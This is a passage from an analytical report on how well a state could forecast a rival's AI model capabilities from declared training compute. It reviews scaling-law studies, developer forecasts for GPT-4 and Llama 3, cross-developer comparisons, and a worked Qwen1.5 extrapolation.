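The finding about two orders of magnitude comes from one old model family on one maths test, and *Hinted Scaling Laws* reports a good forecast over three orders. Even so, a forecast over a factor of 6.7 gives State A little evidence about a factor of a thousand.

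Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network, instead of using a fixed formula, to forecast how a language model's scores would change during the rest of its training. The network learned from 144 training runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. To forecast a new run, it needs the model's scores during the first 20 percent of training and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens in a sample of text.

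The network's forecasts for the rest of each run were off by 1.99 points on average. Two-stage logistic curves were off by 3.56, even though the researchers gave them the true loss at every point. The second stage therefore causes considerable error by itself, separate from the compounding that the Apple group described. Most of the network's advantage came from using the model's earlier scores, and only about a tenth came from the token probabilities.

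An error of 2 points is also less impressive on a test where scores barely vary. On MMLU, the network missed by 2.0 points and the logistic curves by 3.6, but always guessing the average score from the training runs would have missed by only 3.9. The predictions also covered only a short range of compute. Model size stays the same during a run, so going from 20 percent of the training to the end increases compute at most fivefold.

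Unlike the Apple formula, the network gives a range around each forecast. These ranges were meant to contain 80 percent of the true scores and contained 77.6 percent. A state deciding how to respond to a rival would need a well-calibrated range at least as much as a central estimate.

### Why most tasks can still be unpredictable

Lourie and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text. Only 18 tasks (39 percent) had scores that lay close to a straight line when plotted against a transformed version of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or suddenly jumped.

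They also found that small changes in the experiment could change the pattern. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study with different model designs and question formats. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in the first study but improved predictably in the second, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared in the first study but not in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss to show it.

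The text used to measure loss also affected the results. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on one dataset appeared to improve faster on a question-answering test than models trained on another, but the order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. Declared losses could therefore mislead State A about which of two models is better at a task, even if both developers measured them honestly on the same text.

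These results are compatible with the small errors reported by the Apple group and by Hu and colleagues, partly because Lourie and colleagues examined the shape of the relationship between loss and score and did not forecast scores from compute. Some of the tasks they counted as irregular followed an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat part but is the shape the two-stage method assumes. A task with no trend can also produce a small average error if its scores stay near chance.

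The choice of tasks and models also matters. The Apple group used twelve popular tests and a single training recipe, and when fitting the curves it left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. It warns that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test. Lourie and colleagues included many tasks on which small models had hardly begun to improve, and mixed results from different collections of training data. Both choices would probably make the curves more irregular.

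Lourie, Hu and Cho are also among the researchers behind the neural network. They and their co-authors conclude that existing forecasts fail because their formulas are too rigid, and that the underlying problem may be tractable. That seems right for a developer who can watch a model train. Another response is to forecast only the tasks whose scores follow compute predictably, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) mentions a method for identifying them. But State A can't choose its tasks this way, because it cares about attacks on its power grid whether or not the ability to carry them out follows a smooth curve.

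### What the forecaster must have

The successful forecasts all used smaller models from the same series or earlier results from the same training run:

| Forecast | Compute of target relative to the models or checkpoints used | Error | What the forecaster needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average over 12 tests | Smaller models with the same recipe and tokens per parameter |
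| Hu and colleagues | Up to 5 times | 1.99 points on average over 66 tasks | Scores and token probabilities from the first fifth of the run |
| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues | About 100 times | About 10 percent of the negative log success rate | Smaller models and checkpoints from the same family |
| *Hinted Scaling Laws* | 1,000 times | Within 3 points on one maths test | Smaller models from the same series, tested with hints |

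State A could train its own series of models. If test scores can be extrapolated across at most two orders of magnitude of compute, forecasting a 10²⁶ FLOP model would take runs of about 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed could finish one such run in about three days, so cost is a minor obstacle for a state with a serious AI programme. The larger problem, as with predicting loss, is that State A would be training these models with its own recipe and not State B's.

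Hu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how inaccurate State A's predictions could be. They tested their logistic curves on model families not used to fit them, which differed in training data, size and, in one case, architecture. The errors were about four times as large as on new runs of the models used for fitting, even though the curves were applied to the true loss, which State A would have to estimate. The neural network was much more accurate on the new families, but it needed data from the first fifth of each run.

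The tests are also easier than the ones State A would care about most. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that earlier methods had not been tried on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. The Apple group stopped at pre-training and warns that later training can change the scores, so its formula may not hold for the finished model State B would use.

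## Forecasts developers made before training their own models

Before a developer trains a large model, it has usually tried the same recipe on many smaller ones. State A would have to forecast State B's model without having run those tests. Developers' forecasts for their own models are therefore the best case when predicting ability from compute, and State A should expect its forecasts to be less accurate.

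### GPT-4

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 was too expensive to tune by trial and error at full size, so OpenAI developed training methods that behaved predictably as models grew. It then used small models to make two kinds of forecast about GPT-4.

The first was of loss, using this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss, C is training compute, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run started, without looking at partial results. It measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The final loss fell on the predicted curve in OpenAI's chart, but OpenAI gives no figure for the error.

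The second forecast was for HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. Here the small models had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. Since scores are harder to forecast than loss, OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed:

−mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

α and k are positive constants. This average does not determine the usual test score. Suppose one model solves an easy problem in 90 percent of its attempts and a hard one in 10 percent, while another solves both in 30 percent. The average logarithm is the same for both models, but the first has an average pass rate of 50 percent and the second only 30. OpenAI sorted the problems into groups of similar difficulty, which probably made this less of an issue.

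OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six difficulty groups, based on how smaller models performed. It could use only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because it could not estimate very low pass rates. It registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before the run. It plotted the result for one group, the third easiest, where the prediction was very close. It says the other five predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Again, it does not report the size of the errors as numbers.

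The 15 missing problems are the most relevant to State A, which wants to know whether a large model can do something that smaller models can't. OpenAI's method works only on problems that smaller models sometimes solve. OpenAI suspected that its formula held for all the problems but did not show this.

OpenAI also gives an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, in cases where the outcome suggests the wrong answer. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones did worse, so a forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail. Instead, GPT-4 reversed the trend. This kind of error is the more dangerous one for State A, because it would lead State A to mistake a capable model for a harmless one.

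Outsiders could not have reproduced either forecast. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and training compute secret, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

### Llama 3

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is much more open. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Beforehand, Meta trained small models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each. It used them to choose the large model's size and data, and to forecast its score on ARC Challenge, the school science test, in two steps:

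1. Meta fitted a straight line that relates training compute to the loss on the right answers, using only the small models.
2. It fitted an S-shaped curve that relates this loss to the share of questions answered correctly, using the small models and the older Llama 2 family.

The 405-billion-parameter model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs, a gap Meta rounds to four orders of magnitude. Only the first step had to extrapolate across that whole gap, because the curve in the second step also included the largest Llama 2 model, which used about a fiftieth of the 405-billion-parameter model's compute.

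Llama 2 used a different data mixture and a different way of dividing text into tokens. The second step still worked, which is mildly encouraging for State A because it suggests that the relationship between loss on the answers and test scores can carry over to a new recipe. But Meta built both families, and Hu and colleagues found much larger errors when they applied such curves to unfamiliar model families.

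Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and says that it slightly underestimated the final score, but does not say by how much. ARC Challenge was also easy to forecast. In Meta's comparison of finished models, GPT-4 scored 96.4 percent on it and the largest Llama 3 model scored 96.9, so a guess that Llama 3 would match GPT-4 would have been off by half a point. The same guess would have been off by about 10 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4 scored 41.4 percent and Llama 3 scored 51.1. A forecast for GPQA would have been a better test of the method, but Meta published only the one for ARC Challenge.

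Small and large models can also respond differently to the same data. When Meta added practice problems from GSM8K and MATH at the end of pre-training, its 8-billion-parameter model's scores on them rose by 24.0 and 6.4 percent respectively, but its 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. A curve fitted to small models that had seen such problems could therefore give badly wrong predictions for a large one.

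An outsider can't fully reproduce Meta's calculations from the published details. Meta's formula for the best number of training tokens, with the constants as printed, gives about 10.5 trillion for 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Meta reports 16.55 trillion. Rounding explains only part of the difference.

### Forecasts published in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before future large training runs, and that it hoped others would do the same. We found no later forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or by Meta since Llama 3, though their recent technical reports may contain some. The newer forecasts we found come from other developers and involve much less compute than the largest current runs.

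The most detailed is from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, argue that one curve can't describe a whole test, because some questions become easy for models much earlier than others. They trained nine models with 122 million to 70 billion parameters and used the eight smaller ones to predict the scores of the largest:

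1. They ran each small model 100 times on every question and recorded the pass rates.
2. They grouped questions whose pass rates changed with model size in a similar way.
3. They fitted a curve to each group and dropped the groups that showed no reliable improvement.
4. They extended the remaining curves to the large model's compute.
5. They converted the result into a score for the full test, using existing models to work out how the two were related.

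The curve for each group has this form:

score = g + (1 − g) · e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

Here g is the score from guessing, c limits how high the score can go, and a and b set how it rises with compute C.

The team compared its method with four others on eight tests of maths, code, reasoning and knowledge. The errors are in percentage points:

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping questions by difficulty | 1.55 | 2.68 |
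| Directly from compute to score | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Pass rates, similar to OpenAI's method | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Several power laws joined together | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| From compute to loss, then to score | 5.29 | 9.39 |

The direct forecast did better than the forecast made through loss, as Krajewski and colleagues at Apple also found. OpenAI's approach looks less impressive here than in its own report, probably because ByteDance applied it to whole tests instead of selected problems. However, ByteDance was testing its own version of a rival's method.

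An average error of 1.55 points is very good but probably a little optimistic. This seems to have been a back-test, since Xu and colleagues describe the 70-billion-parameter model as already trained. They kept its results out of the fitting but used them to compare versions of the method. A forecaster who had to choose a version before training might have chosen a worse one. Four other ways of grouping the questions had average errors of about 2.5 to 3.4 points. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, removing the allowance for guessing raised the error from 0.47 to 11.65 points.

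This forecast also extrapolated a shorter distance than the GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts. The team increased the data in proportion to model size, so if the 12-billion-parameter model mentioned in the paper was the largest of the eight, the 70-billion-parameter model had only about 34 times as much compute.

Changing the design made the forecasts less accurate. The team reused its groups of questions for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. The average error over seven tests was 3.11 points, about twice the original design's, and the largest was 8.11. The training schedule also matters, because at the same loss, models whose learning rate fell during training scored worse on GSM8K than models with a constant rate. State A would therefore need to know State B's schedule to predict such scores, even if it knew the loss exactly.

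ByteDance's forecasts also stop before the end of pre-training, when developers often lower the learning rate and switch to better data. Xu and colleagues warn that this stage can improve a model quickly and is harder to predict.

Marin, an open research project, registers its forecasts in advance. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, Marin predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2 percent, using 300 times less compute than the 10²³ FLOP training run. The model's test scores were much harder to predict. The standard method in *Hinted Scaling Laws* put its GSM8K score 12 points too low. A developer can therefore predict a model's loss accurately and still be far off about its capabilities.

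Marin made another forecast for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, also trained with 10²³ FLOP. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 and the model then achieved a lower one. This was good news for Marin, but if State B's model beats State A's forecast, State A has underestimated that model.

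### Selective publication

Developers choose which forecasts to publish, usually after they know the results. OpenAI plotted its forecast for one of six groups of coding problems, and Meta showed its forecast for one test. Outsiders can't tell how many other forecasts the companies made or how those turned out, though neither company necessarily hid any failures.

A developer can make its forecasting method look far more precise than it is by publishing only its best forecast. Suppose it forecasts its model's scores on ten unrelated tests, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. There is about an 80 percent chance that at least one forecast will be within one point of the true score, and the developer could publish that one without the other nine.

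Registering forecasts in advance prevents a developer from adjusting them later, but it reveals failures only if the register is public or someone else holds it. Publishing the small-scale results also lets outsiders try other curves on the same data. Krajewski and colleagues released the losses and test results for all their models. OpenAI published its fitted curves, but not the runs behind them in a form that outsiders could reuse. Independent checks are useful because a literature survey cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce. The paper gives a more favorable assessment of small models, provided that researchers tune them rigorously.

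The published forecasts are also limited to school science, maths, short programs, reasoning and general knowledge. None predicts whether a model can break into a defended network, which would involve many dependent steps and an opponent who reacts.

### What State A would need to make the same forecast

To forecast State B's model as well as these developers forecast their own, State A would need:

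- **The size of the run.** This means its compute, and also the number of parameters and training tokens.
- **The recipe.** State A would need the architecture, the data mixture, the method of dividing text into tokens, the learning-rate schedule, and any change of data near the end.
- **A series of small models trained with that recipe.** It would also need to know how much compute went into each.
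- **Those models' results on the relevant test.** The useful results are the loss on the right answers or the pass rates over many attempts, since a plain score may be zero for every small model.
- **Results from some larger models.** These show how loss or partial scores translate into full test scores near the level of the target, as Llama 2 did for Meta.
- **The test itself, with correct answers.**

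A declaration of compute alone would provide only part of the first item. State A could write its own test and afford the small runs. It might also be able to use openly released models as the larger ones, since Xu and colleagues found that outside models often worked for their final step.

State A would lack State B's recipe and data. State B could instead disclose results from its own small runs, but State A would have to check that those runs used the same recipe as the large model.

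## Comparisons across many developers' models

State A cannot train models with State B's recipe, but it can study the models that many developers have released. These developers' recipes differ from one another, much as State B's differs from State A's. The variation in capabilities among released models trained with similar compute is therefore a rough guide to how wrong State A's predictions could be.

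### A back-test on early language models

David Owen made an early attempt in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He collected results for 11 model architectures at 36 different sizes, which covered five orders of magnitude of compute. The scores came from MMLU and from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks. The method had four steps:

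1. Estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, using a scaling law.
2. Convert the loss into "scaled compute", the least compute that could have reached it with the best split between model size and data.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve of score against scaled compute, leaving out the models with the most compute.
4. Extend the curve and compare it with the scores of the models left out.

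The second step corrects for small models trained on a lot of text, such as the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model from earlier. It requires the parameter and token counts, which a declaration of compute alone would not include.

For scores averaged over many tasks, Owen's typical error was 6 percentage points when forecasting to ten times more compute, and it grew gradually with distance. At the recent pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. The Apple group's error was only 2 points, but it forecast over a shorter distance and used a single training recipe. Owen's forecasts also needed data from some models that had already begun to improve.

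The study's long-range forecast put BIG-Bench performance at 80 percent, which it treats as human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90 percent chance of reaching that level by 5 × 10²⁶. The second figure is about eight times the first, which leaves much room for error even for an average over many tasks.

Individual tasks were much less predictable. More than half had errors below 10 percent, but some had far larger errors, particularly tasks scored as multiple choice. The forecasts still beat both chance and a simple guess based on each task's average. But State A can't know beforehand whether the task it cares about is one of the predictable ones.

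### Putting many tests on one scale

Comparisons like Owen's run into a practical problem, which is that tests wear out. Once most new models score close to 100 percent, developers move to harder tests, and old and new models no longer have scores in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model has an ability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α:

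score = σ(α · (C − D))

The function σ is again an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability and is shallow for a test that mixes easy and hard questions.

In a hypothetical example, an easy test has a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.2, while a hard test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. The formula gives these scores:

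| Model's ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 88% | 12% |
| 140 | 98% | 27% |

Suppose one model took only the easy test and scored 88 percent, and another took only the hard test and scored 27 percent. The second model has higher ability despite its lower score. The difficulties come from the scores of other models that took both tests. Ho and colleagues fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

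The index is calculated without using training compute, so any relationship between the two is an empirical finding. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Within three generations of Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in compute added the equivalent of 6 to 11 points on Epoch's scale, or about 9 on average.

The index has a margin of error even for a model that researchers can test directly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The width of that interval is about three-quarters of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

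A general index can also miss the ability State A cares about. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component tests, but the lowest is 0.46, which means the index accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in scores on that test. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its own field. It publishes a separate index for cyber abilities, which would be more relevant to the power grid.

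### How much models with the same compute differ

The cleanest comparison at equal training compute is between two settings of the same model. In scores published by Epoch AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets 138.1 when it answers directly and 142.5 when it can reason at length first. At 9 points per tenfold increase in training compute, that difference is about what tripling the compute would add.

Comparisons between different models show a much wider spread. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU, corrected so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted this equation:

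ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score and C is training compute. The period term captures improvements in methods shared across the field, and the developer term captures a particular company's advantage. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

The fitted β was 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score of 30 percent to about 49 percent. Among the larger models from major developers, β was 0.47, and the same increase would raise a score of 30 percent to about 41 percent. Compute explained 32 percent of the variation in performance across all the models and 45 percent among those from ten major developers.

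After the researchers controlled for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would still have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If that spread is roughly symmetrical, a model that the equation predicts will score 50 percent has about an 80 percent chance of scoring between 35 and 65 percent.

State A might only want to know whose model is better. Suppose both states' developers are equally efficient on average, both models come from the same period, and efficiency varies as widely as in this sample, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A model with three times its rival's compute would then be better about 70 percent of the time. With ten times the compute, it would be better about 87 percent of the time, and with a hundred times, 99 percent.

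Some developers use compute more efficiently than others, which widens the range further. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times as much. State A could estimate State B's efficiency advantage only from earlier models whose compute and scores it knew.

The same study attributes 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, but over a very wide range of compute. By its figures, the best model at the end of the period was trained with about 5,000 times the compute of the best model at the start, which far outweighs a 41-fold spread in efficiency. Between two rivals whose compute differs by a factor of three, the spread in efficiency matters more.

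### Models trained for the kind of test they take

Some of the spread comes from how well developers prepared their models for the tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". A developer might, for example, add question-and-answer exercises to the training text or choose the mixture of data that gives the best test scores. This differs from cheating because the model doesn't see the actual test questions.

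One study compared 56 models that had only been pre-trained. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, the school maths test. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, about 100,000 multiple-choice exercises for MMLU and 600,000 maths exercises for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

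They also ran the reverse experiment, giving the extra training to only some of the older models. Those models gained about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the advantage newer models had shown. On two other tests, newer models did no better than older ones until the researchers rewrote the questions as MMLU-style multiple choice. The newer models had probably become better at that kind of question rather than memorised the answers.

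Because of this bias, any high scores State B publishes may partly reflect training for the tests. A curve fitted to other developers' published scores is also affected, because it mixes models that were trained for the tests with models that were not. State A cannot apply the researchers' correction to a model it has no access to. The problem may be worse among open-weight models, since Epoch AI reports some evidence that their developers optimise more aggressively for tests. Many of the reliable compute figures are also for these models, so a curve based on them could overstate the capability that a given amount of compute usually produces.

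After the extra training, the regression in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues explained 99 percent of the variation in MMLU scores and 96 percent in GSM8K scores, and compute accounted for almost all of this. Compute may therefore be a better guide to what a model could do after cheap, specialised training than to what it does on release. That would help State A, because a state that wanted to attack a power grid would presumably train its model for the job. However, the models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the two tests cover only general knowledge and school maths.

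### Compute figures that are themselves guesses

The evidence is thinnest for the models State A would most like to compare. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that scores on the GPQA Diamond science questions rise by about 12 points with every tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. On the MATH Level 5 problems, the gain is about 17 points, but scores vary much more around the trend. These trends leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no compute estimates for them.

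Mertens and colleagues included large closed models by using guesses for their parameter and token counts. The only source they knew of for these counts was the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose figures they describe as subject to substantial uncertainty. They relied on it for 16 models, including some of the most important ones.

One of those figures, a guess for GPT-4.5, looks implausible and may well be ten times too high. The study puts the training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed would need more than three years to do that much computation. A year after GPT-4.5's release, the second International AI Safety Report said only that the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

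An error of this kind can be mistaken for a finding about the model. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently by OpenAI's standards, but a model will also look inefficient if the figure for its compute is too high. Their broad conclusion, that compute is the main source of progress at the frontier, held when they repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute was guessed.

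Random errors in compute figures make a fitted curve flatter than the true relationship and add scatter that looks like differences in efficiency. But if people guess a model's compute partly from its performance, compute and scores appear more closely linked than they are. A verified declaration would give State A an accurate figure for State B's model, but State A would still have to place that figure on a curve built partly from guesses about other developers' models.

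### Compute or release date

If compute figures are this scarce, a forecaster could use a model's release date instead, since newer models tend to be better. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared compute and release date as predictors, using 38 models with scores on six general tests. They fitted curves to the earlier models and predicted the later ones.

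Across all the models, compute was the better predictor, with a typical error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for release date. This makes sense because developers release small and large models at the same time, so release date doesn't distinguish them.

For frontier models the date did better overall. The researchers tried predicting scores directly, and also in two stages, through a general ability score calculated from several tests or through ratings based on users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The errors are in percentage points:

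| Method for frontier models | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through a general ability score | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Through Chatbot Arena ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |

At the frontier, the date reflects both growing compute and improving methods, while compute reflects only the first. But the table's two columns are less directly comparable than they appear, because they cover different sets of models, both small. A frontier model was one that no earlier model had beaten in the date forecasts, and one that no model with less compute had beaten in the compute forecasts. Some of the forecasts also covered only the next two months.

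A more basic problem is that the date predicts capabilities well only for frontier models. To use it, State A would have to assume that State B's model is among the best in the world, which is a large part of what State A wants to find out.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast performance on agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. These tasks are closer to a real attack than exam questions are. The researchers based these forecasts only on release dates, because developers no longer publish training compute for most frontier models. It is therefore unknown whether compute would have predicted the scores better. They forecast success rates for January 2026 on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, of 55 percent for models with a simple set of tools and 66 percent for models with the best publicly known set-ups.

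The tools a model is given can matter more than this. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with the researchers' simple tools and 62 percent with the best public ones. A forecast from training compute alone would be the same in both cases.

Forecasts based on dates also go wrong when the pace of progress changes. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to grow about 90 percent faster in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend as it stood in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, probably because developers had begun to train models to reason at length. A curve based on pre-training compute might have missed the change too, since much of the improvement came from what developers did after pre-training.

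## Fitting one developer's curve from its released models

Much of the error in a pooled curve comes from differences between developers. If State B has already released some models, State A can try to remove that error by fitting a curve of test score against training compute to those models alone. It would then read off the score at the compute State B has declared for its undisclosed model. Because the curve reflects State B's data and methods, State A would not need to know what they are. But it would have to assume that State B built the undisclosed model in much the same way as the released ones.

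### How ability rises with compute within a family

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied about 100 public models. Its main dataset covered 77 pre-trained models from 21 families, with scores on eight tests of knowledge, common sense, maths, programming and similar skills.

Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, so a few underlying abilities could summarise all eight scores. The researchers looked for the weighted combinations of scores that accounted for most of the variation between models. One combination, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent. Adding a second, which emphasised maths and programming, and a third, which mainly reflected programming, brought the total to about 97 percent.

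Within each family, ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ · log₁₀ C + ν

S is ability and C is training compute. The slope θ is the ability gained from a tenfold increase in compute, and the intercept ν sets the height of the line. Each family has its own θ and ν. The lines that Ruan and colleagues fitted for general ability, which has no natural unit, differ a lot:

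| Family | Gain from ten times the compute | Ability at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Falcon | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| OPT | 0.13 | −0.15 |

By these figures, a Llama 2 model would need about 2.6 times as much compute to match a Qwen1.5 model trained with 10²³ FLOP. To match one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need about 1.8 times as much, because the Llama 2 line is steeper.

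The lines accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation within each family, but most families have only three to five models, and a line can easily pass close to so few points. Some of the differences in slope may come from the tests. OPT's scores on MMLU stay within two points of the 25 percent expected from guessing, even though its models range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. If all of State B's released models score that close to guessing, State A could wrongly conclude that State B gains little from extra compute.

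### Forecasts for stronger models

To test their method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 models with more. They used tasks that earlier research had called emergent, and lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that for the two arithmetic tasks. They compared forecasts based on the models' underlying abilities with forecasts from a single curve of score against compute. Their published errors correspond to these typical errors, in percentage points:

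| Task | From compute | From underlying abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The researchers also registered their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. They report that the forecasts based on underlying abilities stayed accurate.

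State A could not make those better forecasts, because they require the large model's scores on other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the method uses the same S-shaped curve as Owen's pooled forecasts but replaces compute with measured abilities. Ruan and colleagues later added a clarification to their paper that the predictions rest on test scores, not training compute. State A could use only the straight line from compute to ability within a family, and Ruan and colleagues' main evidence for that line is how well it fits models they had already tested.

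Their results are more encouraging about the later step from general ability to a practical skill. They used only weaker models to predict how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do on AgentBench, a set of tasks that require many actions in a row, and were typically off by about 1.5 points. On a similar test, AgentBoard, the error for GPT-4 was about 6 points. Programming scores carried the most weight in both forecasts. If State A could somehow estimate the general and programming ability of State B's model, it could probably make a useful prediction of how well the model works as an agent.

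### A worked example with Qwen1.5

Qwen1.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a good family to try this on because Ruan and colleagues list seven of its models, with their parameters, training tokens and MMLU scores. The rule C = 6ND gives the compute:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 39.4% |
| 1.8 billion | 2.4 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 46.7% |
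| 4 billion | 2.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10²² | 56.5% |
| 7 billion | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 62.0% |
| 14 billion | 4 trillion | 3.4 × 10²³ | 69.4% |
| 32 billion | 4 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 74.3% |
| 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 77.2% |

Suppose the 72-billion-parameter model is the undisclosed one. State A knows its compute and has the other six models. A straight line through the raw scores would eventually pass 100 percent, so State A first rescales each score so that guessing counts as zero:

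y = (score − 25) / 75

It then fits a straight line to the log-odds of y, which gives an S-shaped curve for the score itself:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = −2.31 + 1.04 · log₁₀(C / 10²¹)

At the declared 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the right-hand side is 0.94 and y is 0.72. The predicted score is therefore 25 + 75 × 0.72, or 79.0 percent, which is 1.8 points too high.

State A would not know the true score, so it also needs a prediction interval. The usual formula for the standard error of a new point is:

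standard error = s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the typical distance of the released models from the line, in log-odds, n is the number of released models, x is the logarithm of the new model's compute, and x̄ is the mean of x among the released models. The last term grows as the new model's compute gets further from that of the released models. State A multiplies the result by a factor from the t-distribution to allow for uncertainty in s. For an 80 percent interval, the factor is 1.5 with six models and 3.1 with three.

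The table repeats the forecast with fewer models to show how quickly the interval widens. The last column uses the same fitted lines to give the interval for a hypothetical 10²⁶ FLOP model, expressed as a factor of compute. A factor of 2 means the model could perform like one on the fitted line with anywhere from half to twice its declared compute.

| Released models used | Compute of 72B model relative to largest used | Predicted score | 80% interval | Factor at 10²⁶ FLOP |
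|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six (up to 32 billion) | 1.7 times | 79.0% | 76–82% | 1.9 |
| Five (up to 14 billion) | 3.9 times | 79.8% | 76–83% | 2.5 |
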